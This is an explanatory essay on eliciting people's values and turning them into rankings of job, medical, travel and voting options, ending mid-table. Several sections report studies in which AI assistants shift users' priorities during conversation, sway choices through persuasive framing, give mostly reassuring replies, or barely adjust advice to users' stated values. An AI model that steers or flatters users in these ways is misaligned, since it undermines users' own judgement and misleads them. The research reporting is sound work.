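Choices have their own bias. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people about two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people did a *matching* task, in which one figure was missing and they filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally attractive. The more expensive programme cost $55 million in the choice task, so anyone who filled in a lower cost for it was implying that they would take the cheaper programme at that price. On this reasoning, only 4% of the matching group favoured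 the programme that saved more lives.

Tversky and colleagues found the same pattern in various other problems. The most important attribute, such as lives saved, counted for more when people chose than when they matched. Researchers call this the *prominence effect*. People can easily pick the option that is best on the most important attribute and defend that choice to themselves and others. Matching requires them to fill in a number, which makes them think about how much of one attribute is worth how much of another.

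A newer study, *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2020), found an even sharper contrast. Participants said how many male patients one medical project would have to save to be as attractive as another that saved 100 female patients. Between 88% and 95% gave answers that valued men and women equally. When the same people later had to choose between the projects, over 80% chose to help the women. Even a slight reason can settle a choice between options that someone considers equal, so a count of choices can make a weak preference look strong. The result therefore doesn't show that participants placed a large weight on the patients' sex.

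Rating scales seem to fall between choosing and matching. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people favoured the option that scored best on the most important attribute more often when choosing than when rating, and more often when rating than when matching.

These experiments don't establish that any one method reveals what people really want. The researchers who traced most reversals to people overpricing the riskier bet cautioned that calling this "overpricing" didn't mean that people's choices showed their true preferences. For the woman with three offers, choosing between whole jobs will probably give family time more weight than a question that asks her for a number would, and the experiments don't show which answer she should act on.

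### Two errors in stated weights

Even when people give weights directly, they tend to make two mistakes. The first is adjusting too little for an attribute's range, meaning how far apart the options are on it. An attribute should get less weight when its range is narrow. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found too little adjustment with both of the methods they tested. Their index of adjustment is 0 if people ignore the range and 1 if they adjust exactly as much as the theory requires.

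In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) used two experiments to test whether people consider the range between the worst and best available levels of an attribute when they judge how much it matters. When people stated each attribute's importance directly, they almost ignored the range, with a sensitivity index of 0.12. The index was 0.62 for *swing* questions, which ask people to compare going from the worst to the best available level on one attribute with doing so on another. It was highest, between 0.63 and 0.78, for questions about explicit tradeoffs. Fischer's explanation is that people take the range into account to the extent that the question makes them compare differences on one attribute with differences on another.

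The error can change which option looks best. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) describes a hypothetical car buyer who puts 70% of the weight on price and 10% each on fuel economy, performance and style. The buyer is choosing among three cars that cost between $15,900 and $16,100. If the weights stay the same and the calculation treats that $200 as the full range of prices, the cheapest car wins, even though it is better than the others only on price and worse on almost everything else. With Monat's figures, the cheapest car still wins narrowly if the buyer adjusts the weights only as well as people did with Fischer's swing questions.

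Monat cites a 1990 experiment in which graduate students comparing apartments changed their weights as the spread of rents changed, but most of the other studies found weak adjustment or none. One likely reason is that people asked about importance describe their general attitudes rather than a particular tradeoff. Fischer concluded that advisors should ask about swings or tradeoffs. Monat would let people state general importance but score each option against the best and worst levels they can imagine, so that a small difference, such as $200, has only a small effect on the score.

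The second mistake is to give an attribute more weight when someone splits it into parts. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives, divided into three to six attributes in total. Objectives specified in more detail received significantly more weight. This happened with several weighting techniques, though somewhat less with those that inferred weights from judgements of whole options.

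People may make this mistake because they start by giving every item an equal share and then adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) reports results that fit this explanation, from employees of an electric utility who weighted environmental and economic effects. Suppose an assistant asks the woman to divide 100 points among salary, weekly hours, commute, nights away and leave at short notice. Equal shares would give salary 20 points and family time 80, because the other four items all concern family time. If the assistant had listed only salary and family time, each would have started at 50. Splitting family time into four items could therefore push the advice towards the council job.

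However, an advisor can't assume that a particular user makes this mistake. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) uses data from earlier experiments to show that averages across large groups don't describe individuals, and that averaging itself tends to make weights look more equal.

Tradeoff questions handle the range best, but they can bias the weights too. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (2026), Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei asked 336 people to make tradeoffs between three attributes of apartments. The weights depended on whether the questions compared the other attributes with the most important one or the least important one. Using both as reference points reduced the bias.

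### Whether clarification exercises can mislead

If people construct preferences while answering, an exercise meant to reveal their values may also shape those values. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about informed consent, that a doctor who explains the options and asks what the patient wants is helping to create the preference the doctor then promises to respect. MacLean thought doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he offered no simple rules for how.

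*Clarifying values* cites psychological research in which weighing pros and cons led people to focus on attributes that were obvious and easy to put into words, which may not be the ones that matter most to their long-term satisfaction. The woman can easily say that the consultancy pays well and that the insurer is an hour away. She may find it harder to explain why she felt uneasy at one of the interviews, and a list of pros and cons could lead her to discount that feeling.

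The objection also casts doubt on how researchers judge decision aids, which is by whether a person's choice matches their values. That is a sensible aim if the person already held those values before the exercise. If the exercise helped to produce them, a good match shows only that the person's answers and choice were consistent.

The trials give some reassurance. *Clarifying values* found 13 trials that compared decision support with and without a clarification exercise. The exercises improved the process of deciding in five of the eight trials that looked at it, and no trial suggested they made any outcome worse. The larger 2021 review found a small improvement in how well choices matched stated values. The psychological experiments mostly involved hypothetical or familiar decisions, so their results may not carry over to a patient facing a new, complicated one.

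But this reply is incomplete, because a trial that checks choices against stated values can't show whether the exercise distorted those values. Researchers would have to follow people long enough to learn whether they were content with what they chose, and few of the 13 trials measured anything like this. Clarification exercises are probably harmless and often mildly useful, but an advisor who runs one should still allow for a strong feeling that the user can't explain.

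### How talking with a language model can shift priorities

A conversation with an AI assistant can also affect the values it is meant to bring out. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested this with 200 American adults. Each participant read three real dilemmas posted online and wrote advice for each one. In one, someone had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values, rating how much they resembled the people in 19 short descriptions.

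Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 participants spent up to ten minutes discussing the case with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers told the models to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

The conversations shifted people's priorities towards *personal focus*, which covers achievement, power and independence, and away from *social focus*, which covers tradition, security and concern for others. Relative to the people who only read a text, the shift on a six-point scale was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These are small to medium effects (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), about as large as those of exercises designed to change people's values. Most of the shift came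 from higher ratings for achievement and power, while ratings for concern for others hardly fell.

By the third dilemma, the differences from the reading group had shrunk to almost nothing. But a brief shift in priorities can matter if it comes while someone is making a decision, which is when people tend to consult an assistant. Users would also have trouble noticing the shift. Participants rated all three models favourably, and their ratings did not predict whose priorities changed.

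Rahman and colleagues can't say what caused the shift. The conversations took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to reflect may explain part of it. The models, unlike the fixed text, could also bring up new considerations. The researchers suggest that the models passed on the individualist priorities that earlier studies had found in their output, but they didn't test this. They also didn't score which course of action participants recommended, so the study doesn't show whether the shift changed the advice. Participants were advising strangers, and the woman knows far more about her own family than they knew about the people in the dilemmas. That might make her harder to influence, but she might also talk for longer and come back several times.

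It isn't clear that the shift was a mistake, either. Some participants may have realised during the conversation that a person in a dilemma is entitled to consider their own career. The experiment had no correct set of priorities to compare participants' priorities with, but it does show that values someone reports just after talking to a model may partly reflect the conversation. Rahman and colleagues suggest asking about values before the conversation, separately from it, or again later.

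### Treating a statement as evidence

An advisor should treat a stated value as evidence of what matters to a person, and the reliability of that evidence depends on how the person came to state it. When the woman mentions her family without prompting, that is good evidence that family time belongs in the comparison, but poor evidence of how much it matters to her. A statement of fact behind a value deserves more trust. If she says she can't pay the rent on less than a certain salary, she can check the figure against her bank account, and it shouldn't depend on how the advisor asked.

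The advisor should ask in more than one way how much weight a user gives to a value. Suppose a user is choosing between two jobs. The insurer pays £5,000 a year more than the council, but the council job would save her about eight hours of travel a week. When asked to choose, she takes the council job. But she also says she would give up at most £3,000 a year for eight more hours a week at home, which favours the insurer. The advisor should tell her that her answers conflict and why that often happens, then let her decide which better reflects what she wants, rather than average them or pick one without telling her. If both answers had favoured the same job, the advisor could have recommended it with more confidence.

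Asking the same kind of question again is much less useful. GUIDE, the investment system that estimates a user's weights, allows for occasional inconsistent answers, and these random slips tend to cancel out over a long series. Repetition doesn't remove an error caused by the form of the question. If choosing between whole jobs makes the woman overstate family time, ten more such choices will only increase the system's confidence in a weight that is too high.

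## Turning values into a ranking of options

Once an advisor has some idea how much each thing matters to a user, it has to combine those weights with the facts about the options. The usual way is to give each option points and add them up. Suppose a software engineer has three job offers. Job A pays $120,000 a year, takes 55 hours a week and has a 20% risk of a layoff. Job B pays $90,000 for 40 hours a week, with a 5% risk. Job C pays $105,000 for 45 hours, with a 10% risk. The engineer cares most about time outside work, then pay, then security.

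### The additive model

The *additive model* scores each option like this:

score = sum, over all attributes, of weight × scaled performance

*Scaled performance* runs from 0 for the worst available level of an attribute to 1 for the best. C's salary is halfway between the lowest and the highest on offer, so it scores 0.5. The longest and shortest weeks differ by 15 hours, and a 45-hour week is 10 hours shorter than the longest, so it scores 0.667. The weights add up to 1, and the engineer's are 0.50 for time, 0.30 for pay and 0.20 for security.

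| Job | Time (weight 0.50) | Pay (0.30) | Security (0.20) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.617 |

B comes first although it pays the least. The engineer's weights are only estimates, so the advisor should also check how far they could move before a different job came first. A *switch point* is the weight at which the best-scoring option changes. If the weight on pay rises, and the weights on time and security shrink in proportion, B leads until pay reaches 0.40, C leads from 0.40 to 0.57, and A leads above that. The advisor doesn't need to find out whether the weight on pay is 0.25 or 0.35. If the engineer's answers suggest something between 0.35 and 0.45, another question about pay is worth asking. Asking how time compares with security wouldn't help, because each job has the same score on both.

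*Swing weighting* produces weights that suit the available options. The advisor asks the engineer to imagine a job with the worst level of everything: $90,000, 55 hours and a 20% layoff risk. The advisor then asks which one he would improve to its best level if he could improve only one. He picks the hours, and that improvement gets 100 points. He judges the other improvements against it, giving 60 points to a raise from $90,000 to $120,000 and 40 to a cut in layoff risk from 20% to 5%. Dividing each figure by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.50 for hours, 0.30 for salary and 0.20 for layoff risk.

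These weights hold only for these ranges. Pay gets 30 of the 100 points for a difference of $30,000, or one point per $1,000. If A paid only $6,000 more than B, with C in between, pay should get 6 points instead. With time still at 50 and security at 20, pay's weight would be 6 of 76 points, or about 0.08. People who rate importance directly tend to leave pay near 30 points.

That mistake would not change the engineer's recommendation, since B ranks first with either figure. It would matter for someone who gave pay 60 points and time and security 40 together. If A pays $30,000 more, it is the right job for him. If A pays only $6,000 more, his 60 points for pay should fall to 12, and B ranks well ahead. An advisor who kept the 60 would still recommend A, and he would work 15 more hours a week, at four times the layoff risk, for an extra $6,000 a year.

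### Where adding up goes wrong

The calculation above gives every hour equal value, but the engineer may not. If the engineer finds a 45-hour week nearly as good as a 40-hour one and only dreads going beyond 50, C's time score might be 0.9 instead of 0.667. C's total would then rise to 0.733 and overtake B's, with no change in the weights. An advisor can check this by asking whether cutting the week from 55 hours to 50 matters as much as cutting it from 45 to 40.

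Adding scores also assumes *preferential independence*, meaning that the rate at which a person would trade one attribute for another doesn't depend on the remaining attributes. For example, the engineer would want the same extra pay for an extra hour of work whether the job is secure or insecure. This is often roughly true, but it fails when attributes interact. An hour's commute may be tolerable after eight hours in the office but miserable after eleven. The simplest fix is to merge the commute and the working day into one attribute, such as hours away from home. If attributes can't be merged, the advisor can describe whole jobs and ask which the user would take.

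The additive model can also prevent a compromise option from ever ranking first. If C paid less than $100,000, no set of weights would put it first, because any weight on pay large enough to lift C above B would already put A ahead of C. Yet a person who dislikes extremes could sensibly want C, because it is not bad on any criterion. An advisor that shows only the top-scoring option would never mention C.

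Weighted sums handle firm limits badly. If a father says "no night shifts" because nobody else can look after his children, a high enough salary would still make up for the night shifts in a weighted sum. The advisor should remove every job with night shifts first, then score the rest. It should also check that the limit is really firm, since people say "I can't" about things they would do for another $20,000.

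Users refuse to trade some values for a different reason. A user who won't work for an arms manufacturer may face no practical obstacle to doing so, but may find it insulting to be asked what salary would change her mind. Psychologists call these protected values. If an advisor presses for a number, it will get a refusal or an absurdly large figure, and neither is a usable weight. Treating the value as a limit respects what she said, but the advisor still has to find out what the limit covers, such as whether she would object to a software company with one defence contract.

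### Simpler rules

Weights take effort to collect, and the previous steps gave several reasons to doubt them. An advisor could instead weight every attribute equally, which gives B a score of 0.667, C 0.611 and A 0.333, the same order as before.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for simple sums in his 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He found that adding up a few relevant measures with equal weights predicted outcomes such as graduate students' performance better than expert judges did. He argued that people are good at knowing which things matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them in their heads. A simple sum combines them consistently, and refining the weights often adds little.

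Only part of this argument applies to advice. Dawes was predicting an outcome, and his measures tended to be correlated, since students with good grades also tend to have good test scores. When measures are correlated, almost any weights give a similar order. Choices are hard when the attributes conflict, as pay and free time do here, and then the order depends on the weights. Equal weights also ignore the user's stated priorities, but they are a good check. If the user's own weights and equal weights both rank the same job first, the advisor can worry less about having measured the user's weights badly.

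Another shortcut is to ask only for a ranking and turn it into weights with a formula. One formula, *rank sum*, gives three attributes 3, 2 and 1 points out of 6. Another, the *rank-order centroid*, averages all the sets of weights that fit the ranking, which gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. For the engineer's ranking, both formulas put B first. For someone who ranks pay first, rank sum gives pay a weight of 0.50 and C scores highest, while the centroid gives it 0.61 and A scores highest. If pay ranks first with a weight only just above a third, B scores highest. "Pay matters most to me" is compatible with all three jobs, so the job the advisor recommends depends on the choice of formula.

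Elimination doesn't use weights. The user sets a cutoff for the most important attribute, drops every option that misses it, and moves on to the next attribute. A ceiling of 50 hours removes A, and a floor of $100,000 removes B, which leaves C. But a floor of $90,000 and a layoff risk of at most 5% would leave B. Elimination is quick, which helps with hundreds of flights or flats, and it handles firm limits properly. But it can remove an excellent option that narrowly misses an arbitrary cutoff. For most decisions it makes sense to eliminate only on firm limits and use weights for the rest.

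### From a value to attributes

All of these rules start from a list of attributes, and the advisor usually makes its biggest judgements in drawing up that list. The engineer asked for time outside work, but the calculation counted only hours on the job. Suppose A's office is half an hour away, B's is an hour away, and C lets him work from home. With commuting included, a five-day week takes up 60 hours at A, 50 at B and 45 at C. The range is still 15 hours, so his weights can stay the same, but C's score rises to 0.783 and B's drops to 0.533. Counting the commute changes the recommendation more than any plausible adjustment to his weights would.

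People also find it hard to work out which options fit their values. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* surveyed family-practice patients about end-of-life care and found that their importance ratings for some values had almost no connection with their preference for the treatment those values seem to favour. The patients may have had trouble seeing how a treatment would affect something as broad as comfort. An advisor can't assume that a user who states a value has worked out which option serves it, and the same value can sometimes support opposite options.

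Splitting a value into several attributes can also give it too much weight, and an advisor can even misjudge whether the user wants more or less of an attribute. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) includes a student shopping for headphones who wants a heavier pair because light ones feel cheap to him. Most advisors would have assumed that lighter was better.

### LISTEN: weights from a user's own text

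Jovine and colleagues built LISTEN to help people choose from lists too long to read through. The user describes their priorities in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into weights:

1. The model reads the user's text and a definition of each attribute, and proposes a weight for each attribute expressed in numbers.
2. A program rescales every attribute from 0 to 1, scores all the options with the additive model and finds the winner.
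3. The model looks at the winner, with its real figures and any description in words, and criticises it in light of what the user asked for. The price might be too high for that brand, for example.
4. The model proposes new weights, and the program scores everything again.
5. The cycle repeats, for 25 rounds in the main tests.

The model sets the first weights before it has information on how much the options differ, so it may make the range mistake. Showing it the top-scoring option gives it a chance to correct the weights. For example, if the top-scoring flight saves $15 but leaves at 5 a.m., the model can reduce the weight on price.

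In a second version of LISTEN, which uses no weights, the model picks the best option from each of several random batches, then picks the best of those winners.

The researchers tested both versions on four tasks with two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, running each method 40 times. For each task, one person with experience making such choices wrote down their priorities and ranked the options they considered most relevant. A method did well if its pick ranked high on that list. To see how well an additive score could suit each task, the researchers also drew 10,000 random sets of weights and measured *concordance*, the share of sets whose winner appeared anywhere on the person's list.

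| Task | Options | Options the person ranked | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| University exam timetables | 4,938 | 11 (0.2%) | 0.15% |
| Flights, Chicago to New York | 903 | 16 (1.8%) | 0.25% |
| Headphones | 77 | 15 (19.5%) | 5.5% |
| Flights, Ithaca to Reston | 216 | 12 (5.6%) | 33.6% |

The last task was the only one where random weights found a ranked option more often than picking at random would. Some of those weights were perverse, such as a preference for higher prices, but the written priorities also show why adding up weighted scores suits the other tasks badly. The exam planner had a strict order of priorities, minimising one kind of clash before considering the next. The Chicago traveller wouldn't pay more than $400 or leave before 12:30 on the Friday.

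Both versions of LISTEN matched or beat simpler automatic methods, including an equal-weights score and asking the model to rank the whole list at once. The weight-based version did best where concordance was high but could fall behind where it was low. The tournament version performed more consistently across tasks.

The headphones task tested firm limits more directly. The original shopper insisted on wireless over-ear headphones with noise cancellation, a microphone and at least 30 hours of battery life. When the researchers replaced these demands with preferences, concordance rose from 0.055 to 0.244 and the weighted version chose much better, while the tournament did about as well as before. This fits the idea that additive scores handle limits badly. But the comparison isn't clean, because the softer text also changed other wishes. The original shopper preferred a cheaper pair if all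 else was equal, while the new one didn't care about price.

When the researchers deleted the statement of priorities and left only the attribute definitions, Llama's choices generally got worse, as they should have, but Gemini's often changed too little to distinguish from chance. A system can therefore appear to follow a user's values when it would have picked much the same thing for anyone. Four people also read each statement and chose for its author. The best of them did very well, but many picked an option that wasn't on the author's list. Even a page of careful instructions had left out much of what the author wanted, and most people give an assistant only a sentence or two. Each task had only one author, so it is unclear how typical these results are.

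Weights from a language model can also be unstable. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, had small Qwen models play hospital staff and patients. The models rated the importance of waiting time, idle time and overtime in a clinic, and chose between ways of running an emergency department. Their ratings responded to conditions in the clinic, but their choices depended largely on which option came first. In four of six combinations of model and role, what the two options offered did not clearly help to predict the choice once the researchers knew the order. Larger models may do better. Still, an assistant that infers weights by comparing options can easily run each comparison in both orders and discard any answers that change.

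Boresta and colleagues also tried a cautious way of using uncertain weights. A program can consider the whole plausible range of weights, instead of averaging them, and choose the option with the highest worst-case score. Suppose the engineer's weight for pay could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.50. B leads at the midpoint, but its score could fall as low as 0.50, while C's never drops below 0.58, so the cautious rule picks C. In the hospital problems, the two approaches led to different plans in 10 of 16 comparisons for the clinic and 5 of 6 for the emergency department. The cautious rule tends to favour compromises, and the advisor should tell the user that this is why C ranked first.

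### How the matching rule changes the advice

The same answers from a user can lead to different advice, depending on how the system calculates its ranking. The best evidence comes from *voting advice applications*, websites that ask people about political issues and show them which parties or candidates agree with them most. Researchers can keep the answers the same, change the scoring rule and count how many people would get a different result. These applications also matter in practice. In Denmark, 62% of eligible voters used one before the 2022 election, and 45% of users said they followed its advice.

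In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) applied several matching rules to real users' answers from StemWijzer, a popular Dutch tool. Most users would have received different advice under another rule.

Smartvote, the main Swiss tool, measures the gap between a voter and a candidate on each question, multiplies it by the question's weight, squares it, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small ones. If the advisor applies this rule to the engineer's jobs and measures distance from an imaginary job that is best at everything, C is closest at 0.23, followed by B at 0.30 and A at 0.54. With the same facts and weights, B won when the advisor simply added up the scores.

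Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, tested Smartvote with real answers from the Swiss elections of 2019 and 2023. In the most affected cases, changing the matching rule altered how often the tool recommended a party by as much as 105%, while even drastic changes to the numbers behind the "more important" and "less important" buttons altered it by only about 15%. The rule can evidently matter more than the stated priorities. Squaring the differences between answers also favoured moderate answers. Some parties could have made themselves four times as visible by softening every "yes" to "rather yes". Berdoz and colleagues also point out that repeating a question in negative form doubles its weight without anyone being told.

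The answer scale can also change which option ranks first. In *Response Scales in Voting Advice Applications*, Rosema and Louwerse (2016) took the answers of 7,318 people in three Dutch towns, recorded on a 101-position slider, and rounded them to shorter scales. The top party stayed the same for 89% of people with 11 positions, 73% with five, and only 49% with two. Party scores on the five-point scale still correlated at 0.95 with the originals. Most of the changes happened because parties near the top had almost equal scores and swapped places. Rosema and Louwerse conclude that a tool should show a ranked list instead of concentrating on the best match, and an assistant comparing jobs could do the same.

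Two recent studies of Danish tools show that a small change in scoring can change the recommendations. In *It Takes So Little to Change So Much*, Astante, Sinatra and Sekara (2026) used a freedom of information request to get the scoring table for a newspaper's candidate test. For each of 20 questions, the table adds between 0 and 36 points of disagreement, depending on how far apart the user's and candidate's answers are and how important the user says the question is. Raising the entry for complete agreement by one point changed the top candidates for 23 to 27% of users and the top party for about 8 to 10%. However, the users were simulated and answered at random. Such users match no candidate well, so near-ties are probably more common among them than among real voters.

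Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Distances*, simulated voters more realistically by taking real candidates' answers and altering some of them. They studied another Danish test, which offers four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Its developers treat the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" as equal to the step from neutral to "agree", though nobody knows whether voters see it that way. This assumption can change which candidate ranks first. For example, one candidate answers "disagree" where the voter answers "agree" and matches the voter on every other question, for a distance of 2. Another takes the voter's side on every question but feels more strongly about three of them, for a distance of 3, so the first candidate ranks higher. If the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts for only half as much, the second candidate's distance falls to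 1.5 and the order reverses.

In a simulation of a million voters, halving that step changed the top candidates for 28.2% of voters and the top party for 16.6%. Doubling it changed the top candidates for 37.7% and the top party for 21.9%. Shorter steps helped candidates with strong views, and longer steps helped moderates. Knudsen and colleagues estimate that the choice of step size could move 4 to 13 of the 175 seats elected in Denmark, but they describe those figures as loose upper bounds.

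These studies show that the top match can depend on an arbitrary choice of scoring rule. None of them identifies a correct rule, and there may not be one. This problem may be worse for a chat assistant than for a voting tool, because the assistant often doesn't apply an explicit rule that an outsider could rerun. If it does calculate scores, it can repeat the calculation with another reasonable rule and tell the user if the top match changes.

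### Showing people how the options fit

An advisor could also help users work out what matters to them and then let them choose. Witteman, Julien and colleagues (2020), in *What Helps People Make Values-Congruent Medical Decisions?*, tested whether people can turn their values into a choice on their own. In six online experiments with 6,694 American adults, they compared 11 strategies on one imaginary choice between two treatments for colon cancer.

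The largest experiment gave 2,033 people a simple decision. They first said whether they would rather die or live with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. They then chose between two treatments that were the same except that one had a 4% chance of a colostomy and the other had an additional 4% chance of death. The first answer determined which treatment fit their values, so no weights were needed. Even so, 22% of those who got no help chose against the value they had just stated, as did 23% of those who did a standard clarification exercise. Partly interactive exercises lowered the figure to 17 or 18%, and the most interactive one lowered it to 14%.

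Across the six experiments, strategies that used a mathematical model to show people which option fitted their answers improved the match between people's choices and their stated values, while lists of pros and cons and rating scales did not. Witteman and colleagues note that the methods that failed make up more than half of those in common use. They also warn against judging a method by how comfortable people feel afterwards, because people felt more comfortable whether or not their choices improved.

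The team used a hypothetical decision because they suspected that some strategies would harm real patients' choices. They also assumed that people's values were real and stable throughout the session, which research on constructed preferences gives some reason to doubt. A person might also choose against a stated value for a reason that a single question missed. But there is no obvious reason for this to happen less often after an interactive exercise, so at least some of the mismatches were probably mistakes.

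This is a reason for a chat assistant to rank the options for the user. People find that step difficult, so the assistant shouldn't stop after asking good questions, repeating the user's priorities and listing the pros and cons of each offer. It should also say that B fits the engineer's priorities best, that B is better on time and security but worse on pay, and that C would rank above B if pay counted for 40% or more.

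How the assistant words its explanation of the ranking will also influence the user's choice. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, had 529 people choose a coffee or a hotel from options that already matched their stated preferences. Plainly stating how sustainable each option was had essentially no effect on their choices. Significantly more people chose the greener option when a language model framed the same information persuasively (69%) or added that other people choose the greener option (67%). An assistant can therefore rank the options faithfully and still sway the decision through its explanation. The safest explanation gives the figures for every option, including the lower-ranked ones, in the same plain terms.

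## How language models respond when users state their values

When a user asks an assistant whether to move to another city for a job without saying what matters to them, the advice still prioritizes some considerations over others. A model's *default values* are the priorities its advice shows when the user has stated none. These defaults also matter when the user does state values, because the statement changes nothing if the model would have given the same advice without it.

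### What models favour by default

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 real two-option dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums: one on careers, one on friendship, one for men and one for women. GPT-4o labelled each option with the main value behind it, such as fulfilment for moving to a city and stability for staying in a small town. The researchers grouped these values into four categories: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each had to choose an option in every dilemma.

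In all three models, benevolence and connection was the value that lost most often to others. Exploration and growth won significantly more often than connection or security, and about as often as achievement. The order of the options had little effect, since reversing it left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged. Results varied somewhat by forum, with security winning more often and growth less often in the women's forum than in the careers forum.

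People tend to ask for advice about a friendship when it is going badly, so the option that preserves the connection may often be the worse one. The models' choices therefore don't establish that they undervalue relationships. Chen and colleagues did not compare these choices with those of human advisers, which would have helped to settle the question.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) expressed models' defaults as prices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, they had three models choose between hotel rooms for a user, 240 pairs in all, and estimated how much each feature and the price affected the choices. If a harbour view raises a model's chance of picking a room as much as a HK$264 price cut does, the model's implied price for the view is HK$264. The last column of the table gives estimates from Masiero and colleagues (2015) for people choosing a room at a Hong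 Kong hotel.

| Feature (HK$ a night) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |

All three models' choices implied a lower price than people paid for the view and far higher prices for club access and free cancellation. Reusens and colleagues use the guests' prices only for scale, because one hotel's guests don't set the correct price for anyone else. Part of the gap came from the prompt's wording. The prompt described the club at some length, and a shorter description roughly halved its implied price. Adding a sentence about sunsets and famous people's boats to the description of the harbour view about doubled the view's implied price for Gemini and more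 than quadrupled it for the other two models. A hotel that writes longer descriptions could therefore win bookings from users who don't care about the features it describes.

An earlier experiment, *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025), found even larger differences between models. It had six models accept or refuse money on a user's behalf in return for an inconvenience. For an hour's wait before an appointment, the payment at which a model accepted half the time ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Putting the request in the first person cut GPT-4o's price from €5.32 to €2.49. Llama 3.3 70B accepted about €1 in English but refused anything under €1,000 in Chinese. These models are now old and their prices are mainly of historical interest, but at the time, the payment an assistant would accept for a user's time depended heavily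 on which company's model the user had picked. Models also agree little on everyday moral dilemmas, according to work by Sachdeva and van Nuenen cited in *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026).

Defaults also affect how models give advice. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compares replies to 1,280 situations from Reddit. A judge model classed between 91% and nearly 100% of the replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as mainly reassuring, compared with 46% of the human replies that forum communities had selected. The human replies offered support, challenge or practical help depending on the situation. Users who want to hear where they went wrong may have to ask for that.

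Many users state no values that would counter a model's defaults. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues analysed 308,210 conversations from February 2025 in which Claude's replies required judgement rather than just facts. Users stated no values in 55% of them by one of the paper's counts and in 36% by another. Claude's replies supported the user's values in 43% of all these conversations, reframed them in 7% and resisted them in 5%. These figures describe how the replies treated the values, but a reply can warmly endorse a value and still recommend what Claude would have recommended to anyone.

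### Whether patients' statements change the advice

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested for this problem in medicine, using two short cases based on notes about patients on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no regular doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu added to each case a statement from the patient, such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller."

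There were 12 such statements, two opposite ones on each of six subjects: risk, quality versus length of life, cost, natural versus conventional treatment, the burden of treatment, and how much the patient wanted to decide for themselves. In a thirteenth condition, the prompt said that the patient had stated no preferences. Testing four models (GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) on two cases under all 13 conditions took 104 trials.

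Each model recommended a treatment and scored its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). The score without a stated preference shows the model's default. To measure how far a statement moved it, Basu calculated

value sensitivity index = size of the change in score ÷ 4

where 4 is the largest change the scale allows. The index ignores direction, so Basu also counted how often the score moved the way the statement implied. For example, it should fall for a patient who wants the safest option. Only eight of the 12 statements had an expected direction. The other four, on treatment burden and on who decides, should affect how simple the plan is or how many options the patient hears about.

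| Model | Default score | Sensitivity index | Average change in points | Moved in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.156 | 0.6 | 75% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.177 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.130 | 0.5 | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.274 | 1.1 | 100% |

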